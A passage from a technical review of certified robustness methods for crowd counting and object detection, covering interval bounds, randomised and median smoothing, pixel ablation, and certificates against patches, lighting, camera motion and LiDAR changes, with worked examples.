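An operator could compute L and U for a live picture, since only the worst-case error requires the true count. The preprint does not report the average width of the interval from L to U, which would be more informative for live use.

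These certificates apply only to faint noise over the whole image, so none of them covers a patch. Even at 5/255, each pixel value can move by only 2% of its range, while a printed patch can change a pixel from black to white. The capped-cell bound does not cover whole-image noise, because it allows any change inside a small region but none outside it.

The preprint also certifies MCNN against noise with a limited L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. This limit allows the attacker to concentrate the noise in one place, but the largest norm tested was only 2, for which the worst-case error was 697.94. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white in all three colour channels has a norm of √3 ≈ 1.73, and turning two white has a norm of 2.45, so even a two-pixel patch of this kind would exceed the largest limit tested.

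### Intervals for a patch

Interval propagation can also handle patches. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) gave every pixel inside the patch the interval [0, 1] and fixed all other pixels at their original values. They passed these intervals through a classifier and checked whether the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeded the upper bound on every other label's score. The certificate holds only if this is true for every possible patch location.

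The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate pass through the network for every possible patch location. An 81 × 81-pixel patch in a picture of 1,024 × 768 pixels has 944 × 688 = 649,472 possible locations. Chiang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by checking only a few locations at a time, chosen at random or by a second network that predicts where the patch would do most damage. They still checked every location when issuing certificates.

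Their results were modest even on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. In PatchGuard's comparison, the method labelled 47.8% of clean pictures correctly and certified 30.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, while one version of PatchGuard reached 84.6% and 57.7%. Xiang and colleagues considered interval training computationally infeasible for ImageNet-sized pictures, which are still much smaller than a typical surveillance frame.

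For a counter, intervals might be more useful combined with a cap. An 81-pixel patch can reach 225 cells in the earlier example, but it completely covers the squares of at most 49. The squares of the other cells, at least 176, still contain some clean pixels, and those at the edge of the group are mostly clean. Xiang and colleagues note that a cell depends far more on the centre of its square than on the edges, so a patch at the edge has little influence. If interval propagation shows that such a cell cannot exceed 0.05, the bound can use 0.05 instead of the cap of 0.5. The resulting interval is never wider than the capped one. How much narrower it would be depends on whether training can keep the intervals tight without making the count less accurate.

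Chiang and colleagues also extend the method to k altered pixels scattered anywhere in the image. The value of a first-layer neuron can change by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. This bound covers changes that no single patch could produce, without a search over locations.

### Intervals for boxes

Interval methods can also certify a detector's boxes. *Detection as Regression* (2020) calls a box certifiably correct if its IoU with the true box stays above a threshold for all coordinates within proven limits, which it obtains by random sampling. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) instead derives the limits from the network's weights, then calculates the lowest IoU they allow.

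The second step is difficult because applying interval rules to each operation in the IoU formula can give a loose lower bound. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and each edge of the predicted box can be up to 8 pixels from the true edge in either direction. The rules give an intersection of at least 84² = 7,056 pixels and a union of at most 10,000 + 116² − 7,056 = 16,400 pixels. The lower bound on IoU is therefore 0.43, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. This calculation uses the smallest possible predicted box for the intersection and the largest for the union, although both must come from the same box.

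Cohen and colleagues avoid this by showing that the IoU always rises when one edge moves closer to its true position, wherever the other edges are, so the lowest IoU occurs with every edge at one end of its interval. Checking these combinations gives the exact minimum. In this example it is 7,056 / 10,000 = 0.71, and the box passes.

Cohen and colleagues tested small networks that predict a single box, using 40 images of handwritten digits and 40 aerial images of a runway. Plain interval propagation certified no boxes. They also tried CROWN, a verification method that tracks how neurons depend on one another. With noise of up to 0.0004 on the runway images, CROWN certified 97.2% of the boxes using the exact IoU calculation and 25.0% using the simpler one. At 0.0008, the figures were 27.8% and zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step. The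 crowd counter in the Bound Tightening Network tolerated much more noise because it was trained for interval propagation. Cohen and colleagues leave such training for future work.

Certifying individual boxes is not enough to certify a count. Suppose a detector produces 60 candidate boxes, and interval bounds prove that 40 scores stay above the threshold τ, 13 stay below it, and 7 could fall on either side. Before the system removes duplicates, the count must lie between 40 and 47. The upper limit still holds afterwards because this step only removes boxes. The lower limit may fail because one of the 7 uncertain boxes might rise above τ and cause the system to delete several of the 40 as duplicates. Cohen and colleagues' verifier does not yet handle duplicate removal or standard detectors such as YOLO.

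## Bounds from random sampling, and how a certified radius is computed

Interval propagation follows the allowed changes through every layer of a network, and its bounds usually become too loose unless the network was trained for it. Randomised smoothing needs no access to the layers. It runs the network on many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and reports the most common answer or, for a number, the median. A slight change to the picture changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how far the reported answer can move, regardless of the network's internals. The certificate holds only with high probability because it is computed from a random sample.

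### The radius for a label

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the radius for classifiers. (Jeremy Cohen is a different author from the Cohen of *Verification for Object Detection*.) Their method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and reports the label that the underlying classifier returns most often. Let p_A be the probability of that label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The reported label then stays the same under any change whose L2 norm is below

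R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1.

To derive R, suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the picture x. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ, which makes some of them more likely than before and others less. For a noisy picture z, the ratio of the new probability density to the old is

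exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²).

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it is smallest for pictures on the opposite side. The defender's worst case is therefore a classifier that answers A for exactly those pictures. Such a classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on one side and other labels on the other. Along δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so A has a share of p_A when the boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. The attack moves the centre towards this boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of

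Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The runner-up cannot overtake A while A's lowest possible share exceeds the runner-up's highest, and solving this inequality for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius R.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the inverse normal CDF gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16. A change of norm 0.5 could at worst reduce A's share from 99% to 91%. At norm 1.16, A's share could fall to 50% and B's could rise to 50%.

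Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same shares and changes its answer just beyond R. A real network may tolerate larger perturbations, but proving this would require knowing more about it than p_A and p_B.

### From samples to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it in two steps. It first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess which label is A. Then it runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that label, and calculates a lower confidence limit for p_A from the binomial distribution. It uses fresh copies because reusing the first 100 would tend to overestimate the share of a label that won partly by luck. The procedure sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A),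 and it abstains if the lower limit on p_A is not above one half.

Suppose 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive label A. At 99.9% confidence the lower limit is about 0.990, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is again 1.16. If the system runs only 1,000 copies and 991 receive label A, the observed share is the same, but the lower limit falls to about 0.977 and the radius to 1.0.

The number of copies also caps the radius. If all n copies agree, the lower limit at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000, so using 100 times as many copies increases the maximum radius by only about 55%.

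On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy. The classifier used at radius 0.5 labelled 67% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 44% for the one used at 3.0. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, while labelling it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because 100 copies were enough. With that few copies, the system abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius, making the system abstain often.

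Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise. The deterministic bounds for capped cells and tiles do not have this risk.

### A median instead of a vote

A counter returns a number, so noisy copies of an image give a spread of counts with no winning label. The provable limits on the average of these counts depend on the largest count the network could return. Suppose a counter can return anything from 0 to 1,000 and its average over the noisy copies is 44. For a change to the image whose norm equals σ, the best general bound on the average runs from 3 to 240. Without a cap on the count, the average has no upper bound.

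*Detection as Regression* replaces the average with the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. For any change of norm below ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the counts on the original picture's noisy copies:

the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile ≤ new median ≤ the Φ(ε/σ) percentile.

The proof applies the argument for labels to a yes/no question about the count. Let t be the upper percentile. Before the attack, the count is at most t in at least a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy copies. After the attack, this share is still at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0) = 0.5, so the median count is at most t. The same argument gives the lower limit.

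If σ = ε = 0.25, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles, because Φ(−1) = 0.16 and Φ(1) = 0.84. If the noisy copies have a median count of 44, a 16th percentile of 41 and an 84th percentile of 47, the certified count interval is [41, 47]. No change with an L2 norm below 0.25 can move the reported count outside this interval.

Estimating the percentiles from a finite sample makes the interval slightly wider. Among 2,000 copies, the 16th percentile is near the 317th smallest count, but that count may by chance be higher than the true percentile. *Detection as Regression* requires 99.999% confidence for each limit, so a binomial calculation sets the limits at about the 250th smallest and 250th largest counts, which are the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles of the sample. In the example, the interval might grow to [40, 48].

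Percentiles also limit how large ε can be. At ε = 0.5, the interval runs from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. Beyond about 0.63, even the largest of the 2,000 counts is no longer a valid upper limit at this confidence. More noise moves the percentiles back towards the middle, but it also makes the counts less accurate and usually more scattered.

The certificate applies to the median count, which may differ from the counter's output on the picture without noise. For a detector, the median is still a whole number, unless the software averages the middle two counts, which can give a half. The calculation needs no annotations, and it also works on a picture that an attacker has already altered, because this threat set is symmetric too.

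These intervals for a count follow directly from the theorem, but *Detection as Regression* tests the theorem only on bounding boxes. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) is closer to counting, because it applies median smoothing to models that rate a picture's quality with a single number. *COMMIT* (2024) applies median smoothing to the confidence scores of detectors that combine several sensors, to certify them against physical transformations.

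### What median smoothing achieved for detectors

A list of boxes is harder to smooth than a count because the method takes a separate median for each coordinate of each box, so it has to match boxes across noisy copies. If the noise adds a box at the top of the list, every later box moves down a place and the medians mix coordinates from different objects. *Detection as Regression* reduces the problem by sorting boxes by location and by keeping separate lists for each class and for each cell of a 3 × 3 grid. A dog detected in only some copies then does not affect the certificates for cars.

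The detectors had not been trained to handle noise, so the system passes each noisy copy through a denoising network before detection. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the denoiser and the detector are treated as one function. The tests used MS-COCO images with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36. To be certified, a box had to meet an IoU threshold of 0.5 and have a label that was proven not to change.

| Average precision (%) | No smoothing | Smoothed | Certified |
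|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66 | 31.93 | 4.21 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28 | 30.53 | 1.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47 | 29.89 | 1.54 |

Without the denoiser, certified precision with YOLOv3 fell to 0.44%. Even the best result is far below what any application needs, and it requires 2,000 runs of the detector per picture. But the bound appears to be loose. An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 within the certified radius lowered recall by only 1.1%, although the attack algorithm may have missed more damaging changes.

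Calculating certified precision requires a bound on the count, because it uses the largest number of boxes that any allowed change could produce. *Detection as Regression* gets an upper limit on this number by adding up the places in the separate lists that a box could fill, which also adds up the lists' worst cases. Suppose ten lists each contain three boxes in 70% of the noisy copies and four in the other 30%, independently of one another. At ε = σ, and ignoring sampling error, each list has limits of 3 and 4, so the total has limits of 30 and 40. Taking the median of the total directly gives limits of 32 and 34. Someone who needs only a count should therefore smooth the count directly, without matching boxes.

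Certified detection has made little progress with this approach. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) still describe certified defences for object detection as at an early stage. They build a detector whose layers limit how strongly a change in the input can affect the output, and they test it against attacks but do not issue certificates. They say guarantees are hard to obtain because of IoU matching, the removal of duplicate boxes, and the prediction of box coordinates.

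A density map involves none of these steps. If the change in the map were never larger in L2 norm than the change in the picture, the total over N cells could move by at most √N·ε. For a map of 12,288 cells and ε = 0.25, that is 27.7 people, and computing the bound would take a single run of the network and no sampling. It is uncertain whether such a network could count well. Lébé and colleagues leave the part of their detector that predicts box coordinates unconstrained, because the accuracy of constrained networks at predicting numbers remains an open question.

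### Why the radius cannot cover a patch

A colour patch 20 pixels wide contains 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 values. If the attacker changes each value by the full range from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the change is √1,200 ≈ 34.6. In general, a square patch p pixels wide can reach a norm of p√3, which is about 140 for an 81-pixel patch and 282 for a 163-pixel one. The radius in the worked example was 1.16, which is smaller than the norm of changing a single pixel from black to white (√3 ≈ 1.73).

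If a perturbation with a norm of 1.16 is spread evenly over the 20-pixel patch, each value changes by 0.034, or about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. The certificate therefore covers a faint tint in that area but not a printed pattern. Most patches stay well below the maximum norm because few pixels change from one extreme to the other, but a pattern that changes each value by only a tenth of the range already has a norm of 3.5.

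Adding more noise doesn't help, because the amount needed would obscure everything in the picture. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, a radius of 34.6 would need σ = 9.1, a standard deviation about nine times the full range from black to white.

Noise with σ = 0.25 cannot drown out a small patch, even though its total norm over the 2.36 million values of a 1,024 × 768 picture is about 384, more than ten times that of the 20-pixel patch. The proof depends on the noise's component in the direction of the patch. Because the noise points in a random direction, this component has a standard deviation of only 0.25.

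Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, so the radius can grow with resolution. But when the resolution doubles, a printed patch covers twice as many pixels in each direction, and its largest possible norm also doubles, which cancels the gain.

The radius is small even for faint noise spread over the whole picture. On a 1,024 × 768 picture, an L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees robustness only if every value changes by no more than about 0.0008, a fifth of one brightness step. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which aims to speed up certification for classifiers, also describes the radii for this kind of noise as inherently small. Most of its tests on such noise still use 100,000 copies per picture.

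### Keeping only a few pixels

Covering a patch requires a kind of randomness that doesn't depend on how strongly the attacker changes each pixel. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, delete pixels instead of adding noise. Each copy of the picture keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of d and replaces the rest with a symbol for "no information", which is distinct from every colour. If an attacker has changed ρ pixels, the chance that a copy contains at least one of them is

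Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. Every other copy is identical to one from the clean picture, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than Δ. If the winning label's share exceeds 0.5 + Δ, it must still win after the attack.

Using 45 of the 784 pixels in each handwritten digit, the method labelled about 97% of digits correctly, and its median certificate covered changes to any 8 pixels. For 8 pixels, Δ is 0.378, so the winning label needs more than 87.8% of the votes to be certified. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 pixels, far fewer than the 400 in a 20 × 20 patch.

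Wu and colleagues applied this method to crowd counting, also with k = 45. Their theorem compares a counter's density maps for two ablated pictures, one clean and one with a patch, that keep the same 45 pixel positions. The probability that the maps share any given number of their highest cells is at least the chance that all 45 pixels fall inside the patch, and at most the chance that all 45 miss it. They calculate the chance that all 45 miss as 0.9752 for a 20-pixel patch, 0.6611 for an 81-pixel patch and 0.1827 for a 163-pixel patch.

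As stated, the upper limit cannot hold for every counter. A counter that returned the same map for every picture would have complete overlap with probability 1, which is more than 0.9752. The argument behind the theorem instead supports a lower limit of 0.9752 on this probability, because the two ablated pictures, and therefore their maps, are identical whenever the retained pixels miss the patch.

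Even after this correction, the theorem doesn't bound the count, because doubling every value in a map doubles the count but leaves the same cells highest.

A system could bound the effect of an attack by counting people in many ablated copies and reporting the median count. For any t, an attack can change the share of copies with a count of at most t by no more than Δ, so the median after the attack lies between the 0.5 − Δ and 0.5 + Δ quantiles of the clean counts. The table applies this bound to the chances that Wu and colleagues report.

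| Patch width (pixels) | Chance that all 45 pixels miss it | Percentile shift Δ | Limits on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9752 | 0.025 | 47.5th to 52.5th percentile |
| 40 | 0.9043 | 0.096 | 40.4th to 59.6th percentile |
| 81 | 0.6611 | 0.339 | 16.1st to 83.9th percentile |
| 163 | 0.1827 | 0.817 | none |

There is no bound for the largest patch because most copies contain some of it, so the attacker may control the median completely. With k = 45, the bound disappears once a patch covers about 1.5% of the picture. To get any bound for the 163-pixel patch, the system could keep at most 18 pixels.

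The figures also depend on image size. The four probabilities match an image of about 717,000 pixels, but the percentages of the image that Wu and colleagues give for the same patches imply about 525,000. At the smaller size, the probability of missing the 81-pixel patch falls from 0.66 to 0.57, and the percentile shift rises to 0.43.

The limits for small patches assume a counter that sees only 45 of 717,000 pixels, which contain very little information about a crowd. That is one pixel in 16,000, whereas 45 pixels of a handwritten digit image would be one in 17. Such a counter would probably return a number close to the average crowd size in its training data for every copy. The percentiles would then lie close together and the certified interval would be narrow, but the count would be almost useless.

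### What the reported errors measure

Wu and colleagues report much more accurate counts than 45 pixels could allow. After they retrained CSRNet with ablation, its mean absolute error under the 163-pixel patch was 341.53, compared with 463.53 for the original network. On clean pictures, retraining raised the error only from 68.20 to 75.28.

They do not state whether the test pictures were whole or ablated, but they were probably whole. They describe ablation as a training step, in which each pass through the data keeps a different random set of pixels, and they mention no ablation, voting or median at test time. The clean errors also suggest whole pictures, since a network could hardly come within about seven people of its normal error from only 45 pixels. MCNN's clean error was 117.32 when training kept 45 pixels and 127.68 when it kept 200. If the test pictures had been ablated, the extra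 pixels should have lowered the error.

The error of 341.53 was produced by one attack and is not a limit on the error under every attack. The theorem doesn't give such a limit. It compares ablated pictures, so it doesn't apply if the tests used whole pictures, with the patch in full view. If the tests used ablated pictures, the theorem still doesn't bound the total. The certificate derived from the median doesn't give a limit either, because it has no bound for this patch.

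Even without a proof of robustness, ablation training compares well with adversarial training. With MCNN and an 81-pixel patch, the error was 253.32 after ablation training and 282.37 after adversarial training. Ablation training also gave an error about four people lower on clean images. All five counters that Wu and colleagues retrained had smaller errors under attack than before, but larger errors on clean images.

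### Keeping a block or a column

Keeping scattered pixels is a poor choice against a patch because it gives the same protection against any 6,561 changed pixels, wherever they are in the picture, while an 81-by-81-pixel patch can change only pixels that lie together. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), also by Levine and Feizi, keeps a connected block or column of pixels instead.

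Salman and colleagues square their limit for columns to get the limit for blocks b pixels wide, so a patch m pixels wide touches at most (m + b − 1)² blocks. On a 1,024 × 768 picture with an 81-pixel patch, a block 128 pixels wide has at most 208² = 43,264 affected positions out of 786,432, or 5.5%. The corresponding figure for 45 scattered pixels is 31%. The block keeps 364 times as many pixels but is much less likely to include part of the patch.

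There are also few enough blocks or columns to evaluate every one, which is why Levine and Feizi call the method derandomised. The certificate therefore has no sampling error and does not depend on keeping random numbers secret. Columns take much less computation than blocks, because a 224 × 224 picture has 224 columns but 50,176 blocks. Salman and colleagues made blocks practical on ImageNet only by skipping most positions and using vision transformers, which can leave out the deleted parts of a picture.

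In tests with 5 × 5 patches on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, columns certified more pictures than blocks did. A column presumably helps the classifier more because it crosses the whole height of the object. The advantage doesn't come from touching the patch less often. In the 224-pixel example with a 32-pixel patch, a column 19 pixels wide has a 22% chance of touching the patch, compared with 18% for a block of about the same area. Levine and Feizi also found that the best column width hardly depended on the size of the patch, so one trained network can be used for many patch sizes.

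For a count, the blocks' votes must be combined differently. Adding their counts works better than taking the median, because each block contains a different part of the crowd. If everyone stands in one corner of a public square, most blocks are empty and the median is zero. Adding the counts turns the method into an overlapping version of the capped tiles.

Suppose blocks 128 pixels wide start every 16 pixels in both directions, and a block that runs past one edge of the picture continues on the opposite side. There are then 64 × 48 = 3,072 blocks, and every pixel lies in 64 of them. The system counts the people in each block, caps each count at 20, adds the counts and divides by 64. An 81-pixel patch touches at most 13 × 13 = 169 blocks, so it can change the total by at most

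169 × 20 / 64 = 52.8 people.

Separate tiles with the same cap gave a limit of 80. The overlapping blocks also reduce errors at the borders, because a person cut in half by one block appears whole in most of the others. However, they need 64 times as much computation as the separate tiles.

For classification, double masking has overtaken column voting, which remains useful mainly for certifying live pictures. For detection, *Detection as Regression* suggested in 2020 that its certificates could be extended to patches using Levine and Feizi's method. The later certified detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, used other methods.

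## Certificates for lighting, blur, camera motion and LiDAR

A modest change in brightness can far exceed the L2 radii certified by ordinary randomised smoothing. Adding 0.1 to every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture produces a change with L2 norm 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8, while the radius in the earlier worked example was 1.16. But a single parameter, the amount added, is enough to describe this change. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) measures the certified radius in terms of such a parameter, which may be a brightness change, a distance in pixels or an angle. In the paper's tests, random brightness changes of up to 40% cut the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 19.6%.

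Nearly all certificates of this kind are for classifiers. *COMMIT* certifies a detector, but no published method certifies a count. The count intervals below follow from theorems that researchers have tested only on other tasks.

### Adding noise to the parameter

The system applies a random amount of the attacker's type of change to each copy of the picture, rather than altering every pixel independently. Two brightness changes in a row have the same effect as one change equal to their sum, so if the attacker brightens the picture by 0.10 and a copy adds a random 0.05, the result is the original picture brightened by 0.15. The attacker has therefore only moved the centre of the noise, and the Gaussian radius formula applies with σ measured in units of brightness.

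Shifts of the whole picture behave in the same way. Let the system move each copy by a random distance with σ = 10 pixels along each axis, and suppose 95% of the copies receive label A and 5% receive label B. The radius is

(10/2) × (1.645 + 1.645) = 16.4 pixels.

No shift of up to 16 pixels in any direction can change the label. This covers a move of 10 pixels right and 12 down, which has a length of 15.6 pixels. The formula does not depend on the image's size.

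Shifting an image leaves a gap on one side. Li and colleagues fill it by mirroring the image and treat two successive shifts as equal to one shift by their sum, which they note is not true if the gap is black. Strictly, it isn't true with mirroring either. If the pixel row 1, 2, 3, 4 moves one place right and then one place back, the 4 is lost. Shifts add exactly if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. An operator can also avoid the problem by testing all 797 whole-pixel shifts with a length of 16 pixels or less. The lowest and highest counts among them form an exact interval, with no sampling error.

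A real camera shift also brings new scenery into view. If three more people enter the frame, the predicted count should rise by three, so a narrow interval is desirable only when the true count stays the same.

Median smoothing applies directly to brightness changes. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2, a brightness change of up to 0.1 keeps the median count between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy counts, because Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If those percentiles are 146 and 153 people, the certified count interval is [146, 153], ignoring sampling error.

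Blur composes by adding variances, so a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 pixels equals a single blur of 5 pixels. Since blur can only increase, Li and colleagues use random amounts that are never negative, and find that an exponential distribution gives larger radii than a Gaussian. If a live picture has already been blurred, an interval computed from it covers only further blur, so the sharp original may lie outside it. Brightening can be reversed, so if an attacker has brightened a picture by 0.1, an interval computed from the altered picture also covers the original, which is 0.1 darker.

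Certifying contrast and brightness changes together takes more work. Li and colleagues write the combined change as e^k(x + b), where b shifts the brightness and k sets the contrast. Applying two such changes in a row gives another of the same form, but their parameters don't simply add, because the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. Li and colleagues account for this by correcting the vote shares before applying the radius formula.

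The formula also allows values above 1, while a real sensor records everything beyond its maximum as white. Once part of a picture saturates, it permanently loses detail, and the formula can no longer produce that picture. A certificate for brightness therefore covers overexposed footage only up to the point where pixels saturate.

### Rotation, scaling and the gaps between tested angles

Rotating a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30° once. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, so the software averages its neighbours, and it does this twice when the picture is rotated twice. Scaling has the same problem. Li and colleagues call these differences interpolation error. Because of this error, adding noise to the rotation angle doesn't give a valid proof of robustness.

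Their solution returns to noise on the pixels. They rotate the picture to N closely spaced angles and certify an ordinary L2 radius at each one. Let R be the smallest of these radii, and let M be the largest L2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest tested angle. If

M < R,

every rotated picture lies within a certified radius, so the label is the same throughout the range.

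M is hard to bound because it covers infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues place a second, finer set of angles between the tested ones and measure the squared distance at each. From the colours of the pixels that pass each point during the rotation, they also derive a limit on how fast the squared distance can change per degree, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the squared distances at two fine angles 0.005° apart are 0.9 and 1.0, and the limit is 40 per degree. Between these angles, the squared distance can exceed their average of 0.95 by at most 40 × 0.005 / 2 = 0.1, so it is at most 1.05. The distance therefore stays below 1.03, and the gap passes because this is less than R = 1.16.

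Measuring distances takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network. With 556 tested angles and 200 finely spaced ones in each gap between them, computing the bound took under two seconds per picture on CIFAR-10. The network runs only at the 556 tested angles, though each may need up to 10,000 noisy copies of the picture. The procedure stops sampling at an angle once its radius is clearly large enough, and stops processing the picture at the first angle that fails.

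The table gives results for ImageNet. The attack columns show accuracy against the stronger attacks that Li and colleagues tried.

| Change | Certified (%) | Defended, under attack (%) | Undefended, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur, standard deviation up to 6 pixels | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
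| Rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness, the certified accuracy is nearly as high as the measured accuracy. For scaling, the certificate is valid, but the defended classifier made more errors than the undefended one under every attack tested.

The method also blacks out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the picture, to avoid sudden changes at the border. This matters less for ImageNet pictures, where the object is usually near the middle, than for counting. In a frame of 1,024 × 768 pixels, the circle leaves out 41% of the area, and a counter would miss everyone standing there.

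Like *TSS*, *GSmooth* (2022) certifies labels. It extends smoothing to more complex image changes and performs about as well as *TSS* on simple ones such as blur and translation.

### Moving the camera

A camera on a mast sways in the wind, and a hovering drone drifts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, certify classifiers against such movement by adding noise to the camera's position or angle. This requires computing what the camera would see from each random position. If the camera moves by t and turns by a rotation R, a point P in the scene appears at the pixel coordinates

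K R⁻¹(P − t) / D,

where K describes the camera's optics and D is the point's depth, its distance along the camera's line of sight. When several points land on the same pixel, the nearest one hides the rest.

How far a point shifts in the image depends on its depth, because the formula divides by depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts a person 5 metres away by 20 pixels and a person 50 metres away by 2 pixels. The method therefore needs the position and colour of every surface that might come into view.

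Hu and colleagues supplied this information from a simulation. They placed each of 20 common indoor objects on a table in a room 3 metres square, and mapped the room as a cloud of coloured points 2.5 millimetres apart. They tested the classifiers on 120 views, each at least 15° from any training view, using 1,000 random camera positions per view. For movement along one axis, the Gaussian formula gives the radius, with σ in metres or degrees. With σ = 10 centimetres, a view is certified for movements of up to 10 centimetres if at least about 84% of the random positions give the right label.

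ResNet-18 labelled 84.2% of the views correctly when the camera stayed still, and 81.7% were certified against camera movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the object. Testing 100 positions per view also left 81.7% correct, so the test found no robust views that the certificates had missed. Training on views from moved cameras raised the certified share for a larger network, ResNet-50, from 55.8% to 81.7%. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

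No such map exists for a public square, because people move and a photograph contains no pixels for someone hidden behind someone else. If the camera drifts 10 centimetres and a hidden person comes into view, the correct count changes too. Pure rotation is easier to certify because turning a camera about its own centre doesn't change which surfaces block others, and depth cancels out of the calculation. A mast-mounted camera that twists slightly is therefore a better candidate for certified counting than a drone that drifts.

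Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, avoid the full map by assuming a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or a runway. A movement of the camera then transforms the picture by the matrix

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where n is the direction the flat surface faces and d its distance from the camera. Only these two facts about the scene are needed, and when t is zero neither is. For each pixel, the method encloses the curve of possible values between straight-line segments. It uses a Lipschitz constant to push the segments outwards until no value can lie beyond them, and passes these limits to a program that checks the network. The result is a deterministic proof, with no random sampling.

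A classifier that reports whether a runway is visible was certified on 16% of test pictures for movements of 10 centimetres, and on 1% for rotations of 1°. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. Traffic-sign classifiers were not certified on any picture for rotations of up to 5° or movements of up to 1 metre, but 178 of the checks ran out of time, so there may be pictures for which no attack exists. On handwritten digits, the certified share fell from 76% for sideways turns of up to 1° to 25% at 5° and zero at 10°.

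Deterministic proofs for scenes with depth cover far smaller movements than random sampling does. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses the same simulated room, with pictures of only 32 × 56 pixels and camera movements of around 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025°. Random sampling covered 10 centimetres, which is ten thousand times as far. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues in its abstract for the deterministic approach because a sampled certificate may be false, which is not good enough where safety is at stake. This objection has some merit at 99% confidence, but more samples can reduce the risk, whereas no one has yet made the deterministic radii large enough to be useful for a swaying camera. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*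 (2024) instead reduces the computation needed for sampling by adding the noise to pixel positions, so that the system projects the scene fewer times.

### Adding, removing and shifting LiDAR points

A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a point cloud, a list of positions in space. An attacker may remove points, shift them, or add new ones, for instance by firing a laser at the sensor. *PointCert* (2023) certifies a point-cloud classifier against all three. It divides the cloud into many smaller ones, classifies each, and takes a vote.

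Adding or removing a point changes only one small cloud, so it can change at most one vote. Shifting a point can change two votes, because the point may leave one small cloud and enter another. Suppose 400 small clouds give 250 votes to "car" and 90 to the runner-up. Each changed vote narrows the gap of 160 by at most 2, so the label survives any 79 additions or removals but only 39 shifts, however far the points move. *PointCert*'s tests show the same two-to-one ratio.

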